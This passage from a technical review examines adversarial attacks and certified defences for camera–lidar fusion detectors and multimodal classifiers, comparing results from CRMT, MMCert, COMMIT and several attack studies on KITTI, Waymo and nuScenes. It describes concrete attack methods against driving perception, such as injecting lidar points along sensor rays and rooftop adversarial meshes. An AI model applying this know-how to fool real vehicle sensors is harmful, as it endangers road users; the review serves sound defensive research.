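Source 1 may be harder to attack than source 2, even though its radius is 1 and source 2's is 8. The bound assumes that the margin keeps falling at its fastest possible rate all the way to zero, which may never happen. Suppose source 1's features saturate, so that its contribution can drop from 3 to 0 but no further. M then stays at 1 or above and no attack on source 1 can succeed, however large, but the formula still gives a radius of 1. An attack of size 8 on source 2 might succeed, as the bound allows.

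The comparison also depends on units. If source 2 is a list of coordinates in metres, its radius is 8 m. If the coordinates are in centimetres, τ₂ is a hundred times smaller and the radius is 800 cm, though the model hasn't changed. The bound for attacks on both sources has a related problem, since it adds the squares of the two perturbations as if they were on the same scale.

A straight-line radius can also seem to cover larger changes than it does. Changing every colour value of a 1600 × 900 image by 2 is invisible, but it moves the image by about 4,160 colour levels in straight-line distance, so a guarantee against such a change would need a radius at least that large.

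Finally, the guarantee depends on finding τ, which Yang, Wei and colleagues acknowledge takes a lot of computation. An estimate from a sample of inputs can be too low, which makes the radius too large and the guarantee false. Upper bounds are safe, but for deep networks they tend to be so high that the radius is too small to be useful.

### How training can favour a fragile source

Ordinary training rewards correct answers on clean data and doesn't penalise a large τ. If one source is easier to learn from, the model comes to rely on it, whether or not it is fragile. The classifier gives that source a larger c, so changes in its margin have a larger effect.

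The other source's margin may also stay small, because little loss remains to train its encoder once the easy source produces confident, correct answers. With two classes and the logistic loss, the training signal is proportional to 1/(1 + e^M), where M is the combined margin. This factor is 0.5 at M = 0 and about 0.018 at M = 4. A small margin for the second source lowers M, and with it the guaranteed radius for both sources. This explanation is consistent with the result in *Modality Competition* that joint training develops good features for only some sources.

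Yang, Wei and colleagues tested the idea on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of about 22,000 ten-second video clips that show 31 kinds of human action. An ordinary model with vision and sound classified 64.3% of clips correctly. Its accuracy fell to 23.0% without sound but only to 48.0% without vision, so it relied mainly on sound. A PGD attack of size 1.0 lowered accuracy to 11.0% when applied to sound and to 61.6% when applied to vision, a much wider gap. This small attack on sound did more damage than removing sound, while attacking vision did much less damage than removing it.

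The vulnerability indicators were also larger for sound, as the theory predicts. However, the indicator is a product, so this doesn't show how much of the difference comes from reliance (c) and how much from fragility (τ). An attack of size 1.0 on sound also isn't necessarily comparable to one of size 1.0 on images.

### Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training

Their remedy, *Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training* (CRMT), is hard to apply to a standard classifier because c and ζ depend on the same weights, so improving one can worsen the other. CRMT therefore changes the last layer. Within each source, every class gets a weight vector of length 1 at right angles to the others. Separate numbers set how much each source counts towards each class. Training has two steps.

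1. Train the whole model with the usual loss plus a penalty that rises when either source, judged alone, scores a wrong class close to the right one. The penalty acts mostly on the weaker source. With two classes and margins of 3 and 0.5, for instance, about 92% of its push goes to the source at 0.5.
2. Freeze the encoders and class vectors, and adjust only how much each source counts, so as to raise the average guaranteed radius.

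The table shows accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds in per cent. Each attack is PGD of size 1.0 on one source.

| Training | Clean | Vision attacked | Sound attacked | Vision missing | Sound missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3 | 61.6 | 11.0 | 48.0 | 23.0 |
| Adversarial | 65.6 | 63.2 | 36.9 | 48.2 | 26.2 |
| CRMT | 75.8 | 68.2 | 32.7 | 56.0 | 59.1 |
| CRMT + adversarial | 76.2 | 69.8 | 46.4 | 54.7 | 62.6 |

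CRMT roughly tripled accuracy under the attack on sound, but adversarial training alone did slightly better. Combining the two scored highest, at 46.4%, but much of the lead over adversarial training alone comes from better clean accuracy. The combination led by 10.6 points on clean clips and by 9.5 points with sound attacked, so the attack lowered both models' accuracy by about the same amount.

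CRMT also nearly removed the model's dependence on sound, as the model did slightly better without sound than without vision. Yet its accuracy was 35.5 points lower under the attack on sound than under the attack on vision, compared with a gap of 50.6 points for the ordinary model. Reliance on one source therefore seems to explain only part of the gap. The rest could come from a more sensitive sound encoder or from the choice of attack sizes.

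The gains varied a lot between datasets. When PGD attacked both sources, CRMT raised accuracy from 26.8% to 46.8% on Kinetics-Sounds, but only from 43.1% to 43.3% on UCF101, where the two inputs are colour frames and optical flow (the motion between frames). All these scores are accuracies under particular attacks, and a stronger attack could lower them, even though the method is described as "certifiable".

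### From the classifier to a detector

The indicators do not carry over directly to a camera–lidar detector. The theorem covers a classifier whose last layer is linear in the joined features, so each source contributes separately to the score. AVOD averages the features from the two sources and then passes them through further layers, where the effect of a change in the image can depend on the lidar data. A detector also predicts positions and sizes, which have no competing class and so no margin of this kind.

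An appendix to the paper extends the bound to models that mix features earlier. Each margin then depends on both inputs, and the denominator for each source gains a term for that source's influence on the other's margin. Suppose changes in source 2 in the example above also affected source 1's margin, adding 1.5 to source 2's indicator of 0.5. The guaranteed radius for source 2 would fall from 8 to 2.

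Such cross-influence appears to be common in driving. According to *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025), damage to one sensor's data can severely degrade what the detector gets from the other. *SARFusion* (2026) attributes strong dependencies between the sensors to the use of tightly coupled features to predict objects, and its own detector has separate camera, lidar and fusion branches.

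CRMT also helped less when the model mixed the sources earlier. On a model whose encoders exchange information midway, it raised accuracy from 32.1% to 33.6% when PGD attacked both sources. For a transformer in which sound and vision influence every feature, Yang, Wei and colleagues used only CRMT's first step, because the architecture doesn't satisfy the assumption behind the second. Accuracy rose from 22.8% to 23.7% with sound attacked and fell from 43.1% to 42.8% with vision attacked. None of their tests used lidar or a driving detector.

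### Guarantees from random sampling

A certificate gives a lower limit on worst-case accuracy that holds for every attack within a stated budget, whereas PGD can only give an upper limit. Many certificates for large networks use randomness instead of τ. The defender runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and takes the majority or median answer. A small attack hardly changes the distribution of these copies, so it can hardly change the result. The guarantee applies to this whole procedure rather than to a single run of the network, and it usually holds only with a stated statistical confidence.

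Two such methods come close to the single-source problem for camera and lidar. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, limit how many elements the attacker can change in each source, such as pixels or sound samples, but not how much each one changes. MMCert keeps a small random sample of each source, runs the model on it, repeats this 100 times and takes the most frequent label. If the attacker can change r₁ of n₁ elements in source 1 and r₂ of n₂ in source 2, and the defender keeps k₁ and k₂, the chance that a sample contains no changed element is

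$$P=\frac{\binom{n_1-r_1}{k_1}}{\binom{n_1}{k_1}}\cdot\frac{\binom{n_2-r_2}{k_2}}{\binom{n_2}{k_2}}.$$

Apart from tiny rounding terms, MMCert certifies the label if the label's share of the samples exceeds the runner-up's by at least 2(1 − P), using conservative estimates of both shares. The theorem also covers single-source attacks, because the unattacked source's factor in P is then 1.

One of MMCert's two test tasks was to mark the free road surface in KITTI scenes, using a colour image and a lidar depth image of 465,750 pixels each. In each sample, MMCert kept 9,000 colour pixels and 1,000 depth pixels. Even if every sample gave the same label, the formula could certify at most 35 changed pixels in the colour image alone, or 322 in the depth image alone. The depth image gets the larger guarantee only because MMCert keeps fewer of its pixels. PGD usually changes nearly every pixel slightly,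 so these certificates do not cover it. The main experiments also let the attacker change both sources, and labelling pixels is simpler than predicting boxes.

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies camera–lidar box detectors against a different threat, changes in the angle or distance of the car ahead. In the driving simulator CARLA, that car turns by up to 30° or stands anywhere from 10 to 15 m away. COMMIT divides this range into small steps, adds random noise to the pixels and point coordinates 1,000 times at each step, and takes the median of the detector's outputs. A theorem covers the gaps between steps, assuming the data change smoothly enough within each step. The paper checks this assumption on examples but doesn't prove it.

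The table gives the percentage of 62 scenes in which COMMIT guaranteed a confidence above 0.8, and the percentage in which it guaranteed an overlap above 0.5 with the true box.

| Detector | Input | Turn: confidence | Turn: overlap | Distance: confidence | Distance: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8 | 0 | 27.4 | 0 |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0 | 53.2 | 61.3 | 48.4 |
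| FocalsConv | Both | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CLOCs was the only detector with a guarantee in every column, while FocalsConv had a guarantee in only one. The zeros for SECOND are partly due to the confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.2 instead of 0.8, its guaranteed detection rate was 100% for both movements.

Moving a car changes the image and the point cloud together, so none of these figures is a single-source result. The theorem could provide one, however. Let Mₓ and Mₚ be the straight-line sizes of the changes to the image and the point cloud, and σₓ and σₚ the noise levels. The median confidence under attack is then at least the q-quantile of the confidences on noisy copies of the clean scene, where

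$$q=\Phi(-s),\qquad s^2=\Big(\frac{M_x}{\sigma_x}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{M_p}{\sigma_p}\Big)^2,$$

with s ≥ 0 and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. For an attack on the camera alone, Mₚ is 0. If Mₓ equals the noise level of 0.25 used for turning cars, q is about 0.16. The detector would then be certain to report the car with a confidence of at least 0.8 if at least 84% of the noisy clean copies did so. This use of the theorem wouldn't need the smoothness assumption, because the size of the attack is given directly. For lidar, it would cover moved points but not added or deleted ones.

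The budgets would be small. COMMIT's images have only 64 × 87 pixels, but changing each colour value by 2/255 (on a scale from 0 to 1) still gives Mₓ ≈ 1.01, and q falls to about 0.00003. Almost every noisy copy would therefore have to yield a confident detection, which 1,000 samples can't establish. More noise raises q but can also make the detector less accurate.

Two later papers also report no certificate for a camera–lidar detector with only one sensor under attack. *Certified Robustness in Automated Driving Perception* (Yin, Zhao et al., 2025) reviews certificates for images and point clouds and recommends applying them to multi-sensor models. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu et al., 2026) certifies models against simultaneous changes to words and images, and tests them mainly on filters for harmful content.

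Delattre, Wu and colleagues also prove that separate certificates for each source don't combine into one that covers changes to both. In the margin example, the radii are 1 and 8, so neither a change of 0.9 to source 1 nor a change of 7 to source 2 can change the answer by itself. Together they could lower the margin by 3.6 + 3.5 = 7.1, more than the 4 needed to change the answer.

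## Does fusion help at all? Fusion models and single-sensor models under the same attack

According to the margin theory, a clean second source makes a model harder to attack through the first. Two teams tested this on fusion detectors that had no defensive training, with different results. Wang and colleagues report that fusion detectors are usually more accurate than single-sensor ones and more robust when an attacker alters one source. Yang and colleagues report that on harder tasks, including object detection, models with three sources are "not significantly better than a unimodal model under the same attack", even though two sources stay clean. Both teams built YOLO detectors, which draw 2D boxes on the camera image, and both used KITTI, so neither the task nor the dataset explains the disagreement.

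### Four YOLO detectors on Waymo

Wang, Wu and Vorobeychik (2020) mainly studied classifiers that decide whether a car is close ahead in *Towards Robust Sensor Fusion in Visual Perception*. In a later version, with Ayan Chakrabarti as a fourth author, they compared four YOLOv4 detectors. One takes only the camera image, one takes only the lidar depth map, and the other two are the early and late fusion models described above. The main test used 202 frames from Waymo's front camera. They then repeated it on 118 KITTI frames, starting the training from the Waymo weights. The table shows mAP on clean data.

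| Detector | Waymo | KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.322 | 0.441 |
| Depth only | 0.238 | 0.323 |
| Early fusion | 0.361 | 0.478 |
| Late fusion | 0.350 | 0.450 |

The paper attacks one sensor at a time with PGD, either across the whole input or only inside the bounding boxes of cars. It plots mAP under attack but doesn't list the values, so the results are better for ranking the models than for comparing them exactly.

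The fusion detectors generally stayed more accurate than the single-sensor ones. When PGD could change the whole image, early fusion did better than late fusion. Lidar attacks did much less damage to the fusion models, especially when they could move only the points inside car boxes.

Part of the fusion models' lead over the image-only model under attack was already there on clean data. On Waymo, the clean lead was 0.039 for early fusion and 0.028 for late fusion. Under a weak attack, a fusion model can lose as much accuracy as the image-only model and still stay ahead.

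Wang and colleagues also tried transfer attacks on Waymo. Image perturbations computed on another model did less damage to a fusion detector than a white-box attack did, so an attacker gains something from knowing how the target combines its sensors. The white-box lidar attack hardly worked, and transferred lidar perturbations were about as ineffective, so we can conclude little about transfer from the lidar results.

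### How ignoring a sensor can look like robustness

On KITTI, the early fusion model was extremely robust to lidar attacks, but Wang and colleagues suspect this was because it relied on lidar even less than it had on Waymo.

In the linear model, a source with zero weight can't affect the output, so no attack on it can succeed. The same goes for a deep network that has learned to ignore its lidar channels. It would get a perfect score for robustness to lidar attacks and would have no protection at all against attacks on the camera. Three invented detectors show the difficulty:

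| Detector | Clean mAP | Lidar attacked | Lidar removed | Image attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores lidar | 32 | 32 | 32 | 8 |
| Uses lidar robustly | 36 | 35 | 30 | 20 |
| Uses lidar, but is fragile | 36 | 12 | 30 | 20 |

The first two detectors look equally robust under the lidar attack. Removing the lidar data or attacking the image tells them apart.

On Waymo, a fusion model that ignored lidar would score about as well as the image-only detector, 0.322, under any lidar attack. The depth-only detector scores 0.238 even without an attack. Fusion is therefore almost certain to beat the depth-only model under lidar attacks, whether or not it combines the sensors usefully. The comparison under image attacks is much more informative, because a fusion model that ignored lidar would have no advantage over the image-only detector there.

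On KITTI, the early fusion model's clean mAP was 0.037 higher than the image-only model's, which suggests that it made some use of the lidar depth map. It may have used only coarse information, such as whether a large object is near or far, which small shifts of the lidar points would not change. In that case it would resemble the second detector in the table more than the first. The gain could also be partly due to chance, because the test had only 118 frames.

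Wang and colleagues tested the 2020 classifiers with one sensor switched off, which gives more direct evidence of what the models rely on. The image dominated the predictions of both the early and the late fusion models. PointNet, which used only the point cloud, was extremely vulnerable even when each coordinate could shift by only 1 m, while the fusion classifiers were almost unaffected by shifts of up to 5 m. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that fusion can make lidar perception less vulnerable, but they also say that the fusion models may effectively ignore lidar.

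Wang and colleagues argue against the second reading by pointing out that the fusion models were more accurate than the image-only ones, but the difference was tiny. With the VGG network, early fusion had an accuracy of 0.992 and the image-only model 0.977, which correspond to 131 and 129 correct answers on 132 validation scenes. With the ResNet network, early fusion was ahead by one scene. Late fusion had essentially no advantage with either network. A lead of one or two scenes is weak evidence that the models used lidar.

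A removal test is also imperfect, because it can overstate how much a model relies on lidar. Setting all lidar channels to zero produces an input unlike anything in the training data, and the model might do badly for that reason. The test works best alongside an attack, as in the video experiment by Yang, Wei and colleagues.

The same question applies to camera–radar fusion. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* tested two object detectors and three depth estimators with blurred or distorted images and with altered radar points. The camera perturbations did severe damage, while the radar perturbations had smaller effects, particularly on the object detectors. The paper attributes this partly to the models' strong dependence on camera features and partly to the steps that filter radar points, match them to the image and weight them by confidence. Filtering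 protects against false radar data, but dependence on the camera only makes the radar look safe. The attack results alone don't show how much each contributes.

### Three sources on KITTI

Yang and colleagues gave their detector the camera image, a depth map from lidar, and a second depth map that another network had estimated from two camera views. They tested two ways of combining these inputs. In concatenation fusion, a small layer learns to combine the stacked features from the three sources. In mean fusion, each source has a complete detector, and the model averages their outputs before the last step that produces boxes.

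The attack was PGD with 10 steps and a budget of 16/256. The table gives AP for cars at moderate difficulty. The last column gives the AP of a model trained only on the two other sources.

| Attacked source | Concatenation | Mean | Model without that source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 93.6 | – |
| Camera image | 14.3 | 12.6 | 90.4 |
| Lidar depth | 1.58 | 3.16 | 93.2 |
| Stereo depth | 3.57 | 3.08 | 92.8 |

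Pedestrians and cyclists fared no better. Their clean AP was between 78 and 88, and under attack it fell to between 4.6 and 15.2.

The sources in this experiment were about as redundant as they could be. A detector using only one source reached a car AP of 92.9 with the image, 87.0 with lidar depth and 88.3 with stereo depth. Any two clean sources were enough for an AP above 90, yet under attack the fusion models missed nearly all the cars or drew their boxes in the wrong places. They failed to use the information available to them, a failure that Kim and Ghosh's linear analysis allows for.

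The camera attack may also have been easier to withstand than a real one. It altered the image but left the stereo depth map clean, even though that map is also computed from camera images. An attacker who altered the image before depth estimation would presumably corrupt two of the three inputs.

The comparison with single-sensor models is less well supported than the collapse itself, because neither the paper nor its supplement reports the AP of a single-sensor KITTI detector under attack. The omission hardly matters when lidar depth is attacked, since a depth-only detector can't score more than 1.58 points below the fusion model. When the camera is attacked, an image-only detector could have scored up to 14.3 points lower, which would be a noticeable but not very useful benefit from fusion.

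Yang and colleagues found the same kind of collapse on EPIC-Kitchens, a set of first-person videos in which the model must name an action from images, motion and sound. The accuracy of concatenation fusion fell from 30.2% on clean data to 0.0% under a PGD attack on any one source. On the third task, classifying film reviewers' opinions as positive or negative, accuracy fell from 79.8% to between 39.5% and 56.9%, where guessing would give 50%.

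Yang and colleagues also ran transfer attacks on the kitchen videos. These were nearly as effective as the white-box attacks, leaving between 0.1% and 0.4% of actions correctly classified. They call this alarming, since the attacker didn't know how the model combined its sources or what the clean sources contained. But the attacker seems to have known much about the rest of the model. The perturbations came from a single-source classifier built on pretrained feature extractors, apparently the same ones the fusion model used. If so, a perturbation that scrambles one model's features would also scramble the other's. Wang and colleagues transferred perturbations between whole detectors, which may be why their attacks weakened more.

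### Depth pixels and lidar points

The two teams attacked lidar differently. Wang and colleagues moved the points and then rebuilt the depth map. Yang and colleagues first projected the points onto the image, spread each one over neighbouring pixels, and smoothed the result, then used PGD to change the finished map. That map had 1280 × 380 pixels, so the attacker controlled 486,400 values, most of them at pixels where lidar had measured nothing. The changes could also be larger, up to about 5 m on an 80 m map, compared with 0.3 m in Wang and colleagues' training.

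Size can't be the whole explanation, because the 2020 fusion classifiers withstood shifts of 5 m. But those classifiers relied mostly on the image, and their task was much easier than drawing boxes. Control over every depth pixel probably gives the attacker far more power than moving points does, but neither team tried both attacks on the same model.

This difference matters only for lidar, because both teams changed camera pixels directly. The image attack still reduced Yang and colleagues' car AP from 93.5 to 14.3.

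### Fusion design and pretraining

Yang and colleagues trained a complete detector for each source, then trained the fusion layer on top of the existing feature extractors. Each branch could therefore already find cars by itself, and each probably had a large influence on the final output. This avoids underusing a source, which can happen when a network learns from all its sources together, but it also gives an attacker three sources to attack effectively. Wang and colleagues' early fusion model could not have been trained this way, since data from both sensors enters its first layer together. It may have had fewer weak points simply because it relied less on one sensor.

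This is conjecture. To test it, someone would have to train the same architecture with and without separate pretraining and attack both versions.

The stage of fusion doesn't have a consistent effect either. Wang and colleagues found early fusion more robust than late fusion in their YOLOv4 detectors, but less robust in their 2020 classifiers. With one of the classifier networks, early fusion was as vulnerable to image attacks as an image-only model, and with the other it was more vulnerable. Yang and colleagues also found early fusion less robust, although they classified actions in video rather than driving data. They treated each of several frames as a source and attacked one. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

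| Frames | Early, clean | Early, attacked | Late, clean | Late, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.7 | 16.3 | 72.4 | 46.9 |
| 3 | 70.2 | 20.8 | 73.0 | 62.0 |
| 5 | 70.9 | 22.5 | 73.5 | 67.0 |

They suggest that early fusion lets the attacked input affect how the network extracts features from the clean inputs, while late fusion prevents this. The explanation is reasonable for these models but predicts the wrong order for the YOLOv4 detectors.

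The late fusion results also weaken the broader claim that redundancy doesn't help. The late fusion model averages its outputs over the frames, and under attack it lost only 6.5 points with five frames and 11 points with three. Mean fusion of three sources on KITTI lost 81 points of car AP when the camera was attacked, so how well averaging works evidently depends on the setting.

### Small test sets

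Wang and colleagues used test sets of 202 and 118 frames, so small gaps between their models may be due to chance. When Yang and colleagues split their KITTI validation data into three parts, the undefended model's clean AP had a standard deviation of 1.3 points for cars and 4.7 points for both pedestrians and cyclists. Early fusion led late fusion by only 1.1 points of clean mAP on Waymo, so that ranking could easily change with other frames.

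Test-set size might account for some of the advantage that Wang and colleagues found for fusion, particularly where the curves are close, but the other team's detector fell from 93.5 to 14.3, a drop far too large for test-set size to explain.

### The size of the attack

The most plausible reason for the disagreement is that Yang and colleagues used a much stronger image attack. Their budget of 16/256 lets each colour value change by up to 16 levels, while Wang and colleagues discuss results at budgets up to 5, presumably also in colour levels.

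A simple model shows how this could reverse the conclusion. Suppose three sensors each give a car a score of 4, and mean fusion reports the car if the average score is above 0. An attack on one sensor lowers that sensor's score by 1 for each unit of budget.

| Budget | Score with one sensor | Mean score with three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 5 | −1 | 2.3 |
| 16 | −12 | −1.3 |

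Fusion triples the budget an attacker needs, from 4 to 12. At a budget of 5, only the fusion detector still finds the car. At 16, both detectors miss it, so an experiment at 16 alone would show no benefit from fusion. Real scores don't fall at a constant rate, and the clean sensors may contribute less than in this example, but the pattern agrees with the margin theory.

Yang and colleagues report only one budget for KITTI, so their results don't show whether fusion helps against weaker attacks. *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (2023) provides some evidence by testing 3D detectors with image budgets from 0 to 8 colour levels. Camera–lidar models lost less accuracy than camera-only models, which the paper attributes to the clean point clouds. This supports Wang and colleagues' conclusion, using a different kind of detector and somewhat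 larger budgets. But the fusion models may have done well mainly because they relied little on the camera, in which case they would be no safer against an attack on lidar.

Results are similarly mixed for attacks that add false lidar points. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), most fusion models resisted simple spoofing that fooled lidar-only detectors but did poorly against attacks designed for fusion models. The simple spoofing generally succeeded less than 5% of the time on AVOD and two other models.

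## Camera attacks and lidar attacks compared on 3D detectors

The fusion models in the last section predicted 2D boxes, and the teams that attacked them had also built them. Engineers built most 3D detectors to achieve high accuracy on a public benchmark, so attacks on these models give a better idea of which sensor is more vulnerable. The results conflict, with lidar more vulnerable in some experiments and the camera in others.

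### AVOD

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report attacks on AVOD using 118 KITTI frames. The model detected only cars and had a clean AP of 0.744. PGD severely degraded detection when applied to either sensor's input, and lidar attacks did more damage. The appendix plots these results but doesn't give the numbers. AVOD has no obvious single-sensor version to compare it with, so the test shows which input was more vulnerable but not whether fusion helped.

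Wang and colleagues suggest that AVOD's BEV map might preserve point shifts that a depth map smooths out. For example, an attacker might shift lidar points on the flat back of a car 20 m ahead by up to 0.15 m in each coordinate. (Wang and colleagues chose this limit for training AVOD, half of what they used for the YOLO models, because AVOD was so vulnerable.) If a point slides sideways along the car's back, the depth map hardly changes, because the neighbouring pixels already hold values of about 20 m. If the point moves forward by 0.15 m, its depth value goes from 20.00 to 20.15, a change of less than 1%. In the BEV map, however, the back of the car is a line about 18 cells long and one cell deep. Each cell is 0.1 m wide, so a shift of 0.15 m towards or away from the car always moves a point out of its cell, and the attacker can break up the line or spread it over several rows.

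Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, attacked AVOD through the image alone. They expected lidar attacks to be easier but considered camera interference more realistic. Their attack has no fixed perturbation budget. It minimises the confidence of the boxes around an object plus a penalty for changing the image, and a binary search sets the penalty's weight. AVOD's final filter outputs only the best of several overlapping boxes, so the attack lowers that box's confidence until it disappears, then targets the box that replaces it.

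On 3,000 KITTI scenes, the attack hid 94.2% of the 10,920 vehicles that AVOD had detected and 97.1% of the 7,585 pedestrians and cyclists. A reversed version made AVOD report nonexistent vehicles with a success rate of 89.1%, but it needed more than four times as much distortion. A single patch, optimised over many scenes and pasted onto each vehicle, hid 64.0% of the vehicles, while patches of random noise hid none. Because the attack could change the image more when an object was hard to hide, these rates don't show how much accuracy AVOD loses under a fixed distortion limit.

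Park and colleagues then paired the image from one scene with the lidar scan from another, in all 360,000 combinations of 600 scenes. AVOD still correctly identified 91% of the objects in the lidar scan. They conclude that AVOD relies mostly on lidar and that the image is an "Achilles' heel" through which an attacker can override it.

An optimised image can override lidar even when a completely wrong image barely matters, because the wrong image is still an ordinary image. Suppose AVOD averages a lidar value of 6 with an image value and reports a car if the result is above 1. If ordinary images give values from −2 to 2, the average stays between 2 and 4, and AVOD always reports the car. An optimised image that gives −10 lowers the average to −2, so AVOD misses the car. A swap test therefore measures how much a detector relies on a sensor under ordinary conditions. That reliance can be low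 even if an attacker can change the output a lot through that sensor. AVOD's design also favours lidar in this test, because it discards candidate boxes that contain no lidar points.

### Objects and loose points above car roofs

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) placed a virtual object on the roofs of cars and tried to hide the cars from MMF, a 2019 fusion detector. The object is a mesh of 320 coloured triangles. Its corners can move up to 0.8 m from the centre along each horizontal axis and 0.5 m vertically. The same mesh has to work on every car in the dataset.

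A simulator adds the mesh to both the image and the lidar scan, so this isn't strictly a single-source attack. To target one sensor, Tu and colleagues pass gradients to the mesh only through that sensor's branch of the network. The other sensor still records the mesh, but the mesh's effect on that branch isn't used in the optimisation. The table shows the percentage of detected cars that the mesh hid on KITTI and on XENITH, a larger dataset from North American cities.

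| Detector | Mesh optimised against | KITTI | XENITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMF | Nothing (random mesh) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| MMF | Lidar | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| MMF | Image | 26.1 | 42.8 |
| MMF | Both | 32.8 | 43.2 |
| Lidar only | Lidar | 31.9 | 23.8 |

Optimising a mesh against lidar hid only 2 to 4 percentage points more cars than a random mesh did. Optimising it against the image hid 20 to 38 points more than the random mesh, and on XENITH this was almost as effective as targeting both sensors. Tu and colleagues conclude that fragile image features cause most of the damage.

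The comparison favoured the image attack, though. The mesh has 162 corners, which give its shape 486 coordinates, and its surface colours add another 24,000 numbers. Lidar gradients can adjust only the shape, because the simulated laser doesn't register colour. Image gradients can adjust both, so the image attack has about fifty times as many numbers to change. A rooftop object also leaves most of the lidar points on the car unchanged. The experiment therefore shows that the camera is the weaker sensor against painted rooftop objects, but not that it is weaker in general.

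The last row shows that the camera both helped and hurt robustness. A mesh optimised against lidar hid 24 to 32% of cars from a lidar-only detector but only 8 to 10% from MMF. However, the camera also gave the attacker another input to attack, and on XENITH the most effective mesh hid far more cars from MMF than from the lidar-only detector.

The mesh could also make MMF falsely detect cars far from it. MMF attaches image features to lidar points by projecting each point onto the image. A point 50 m behind the mesh can land within a few pixels of it and receive the mesh's features. Tu and colleagues give two reasons for such mistakes. Each image feature draws on an area of the image wider than the object, and the camera captures its image in an instant while the lidar is still turning, so the projection is slightly out of date for many points.

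In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) show that lidar attacks on a fusion detector can be strong. They attacked MVX-Net, another 2019 detector that attaches image features to projected points. They added loose points in a 3.6 × 3.6 × 1 m space above a car and left the image unchanged. The attack hid 39% of 100 KITTI cars with 20 added points and 99% with 200, though the improvement slowed after about 100 points.

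The attack uses only points that a roadside laser transmitter could plausibly inject. Each point lies on one of the lidar's actual rays, with at most one point per ray, and all the points fit within a horizontal angle of 10°. The optimiser can therefore move a point only nearer or farther along its ray. If this fails, it starts again from new random positions. The attack nearly always succeeded despite these constraints.

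Distant cars were easier to hide, according to Yang, Ji and colleagues, because they have fewer real points on them. The clean image evidently did not prevent the cars from being hidden. It may even have contributed, since MVX-Net gives each added point the image features of whatever lies behind it, such as a tree or another car.

The 99% success rate for loose points and the 8 to 10% rate for the lidar-optimised mesh come from quite different tasks. Yang, Ji and colleagues optimised a new set of points for each car, and the points could float anywhere in a space the size of a small room. Tu and colleagues needed one mesh shape for thousands of cars, and its points had to lie on the mesh surface.

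### TransFusion and BEVFusion under image attacks

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, give exact accuracies for two fusion detectors at eight image perturbation budgets. Both detectors date from 2022 and had almost the same clean accuracy on the nuScenes validation set. The attacker could alter the images from all six cameras but not the point cloud. The table shows mAP under ten-step PGD and under FGSM, with budgets in colour levels.

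| Budget | TransFusion, PGD | BEVFusion, PGD | TransFusion, FGSM | BEVFusion, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.2 | 68.5 | 67.2 | 68.5 |
| 0.1 | 64.4 | 62.8 | 64.6 | 62.7 |
| 0.2 | 62.5 | 57.3 | 63.3 | 58.5 |
| 0.5 | 57.8 | 44.1 | 61.7 | 52.0 |
| 1 | 48.7 | 30.7 | 60.9 | 48.1 |
| 2 | 36.2 | 19.1 | 60.4 | 46.2 |
| 4 | 28.2 | 11.6 | 60.6 | 46.9 |
| 8 | 28.3 | 7.5 | 61.4 | 50.6 |

At a budget of 8, PGD reduced TransFusion's mAP by more than half and BEVFusion's by almost nine tenths. With FGSM alone, both would have seemed fairly robust. FGSM did less damage at 8 than at 2, because the gradient at the clean image is a poor guide to the loss that far away. TransFusion's mAP under PGD stops falling at a budget of 4. Either camera attacks can't reduce it any further, or ten steps weren't enough to find a better attack.

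*Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) lists a lidar-only mAP of 65.5 for TransFusion and 57.6 for BEVFusion. TransFusion falls below its lidar-only score at a camera attack budget of only 0.1, and BEVFusion at 0.2. These thresholds are approximate, because the lidar-only versions were trained separately and the clean scores in the two papers differ slightly. Rounding the image to whole colour levels would erase changes this small, so the attacker would need access to the data inside the detector's software. Changes at a budget of 1 survive rounding, and they leave both detectors at least 16 points below their lidar-only versions.

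These results also qualify the claim that fusion models lose less accuracy than camera-only ones. It held for NDS under FGSM, but under PGD at a budget of 8, BEVFusion lost 61 points of mAP. BEVFormer, the most accurate camera-only model in the study, scored only 37 before the attack. BEVFormer fell to 0.2, and BEVFusion stayed above that, so the clean point cloud still helped BEVFusion a little.

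Half of the NDS depends on the errors of matched boxes. On this half, TransFusion scored 37.3 of a possible 50 points on clean data and 37.2 under PGD at a budget of 8. BEVFusion fell from 37.2 to 32.4, and BEVFormer fell from 29.4 to 3.5. The fusion detectors missed many objects or lost them among false boxes, but the boxes that still matched were about as accurate as before, presumably because lidar still provided their positions.

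An attacker who can't tailor the perturbation to each frame does much less damage. Zhu and colleagues pasted a digital patch onto every object in the images, covering 10% of the object's 2D box. Patches optimised separately for each frame and object reduced mAP to 46.5 for TransFusion and 29.1 for BEVFusion. With one fixed patch per class, such as a single pattern for all cars, mAP fell only to 65.0 and 61.4.

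### How altered pixels reach the boxes

Both detectors produce their boxes with a transformer, which starts from a list of queries. Each query stands for one possible object and collects information from the feature maps before it becomes a box. The detectors differ mainly in where the queries come from.

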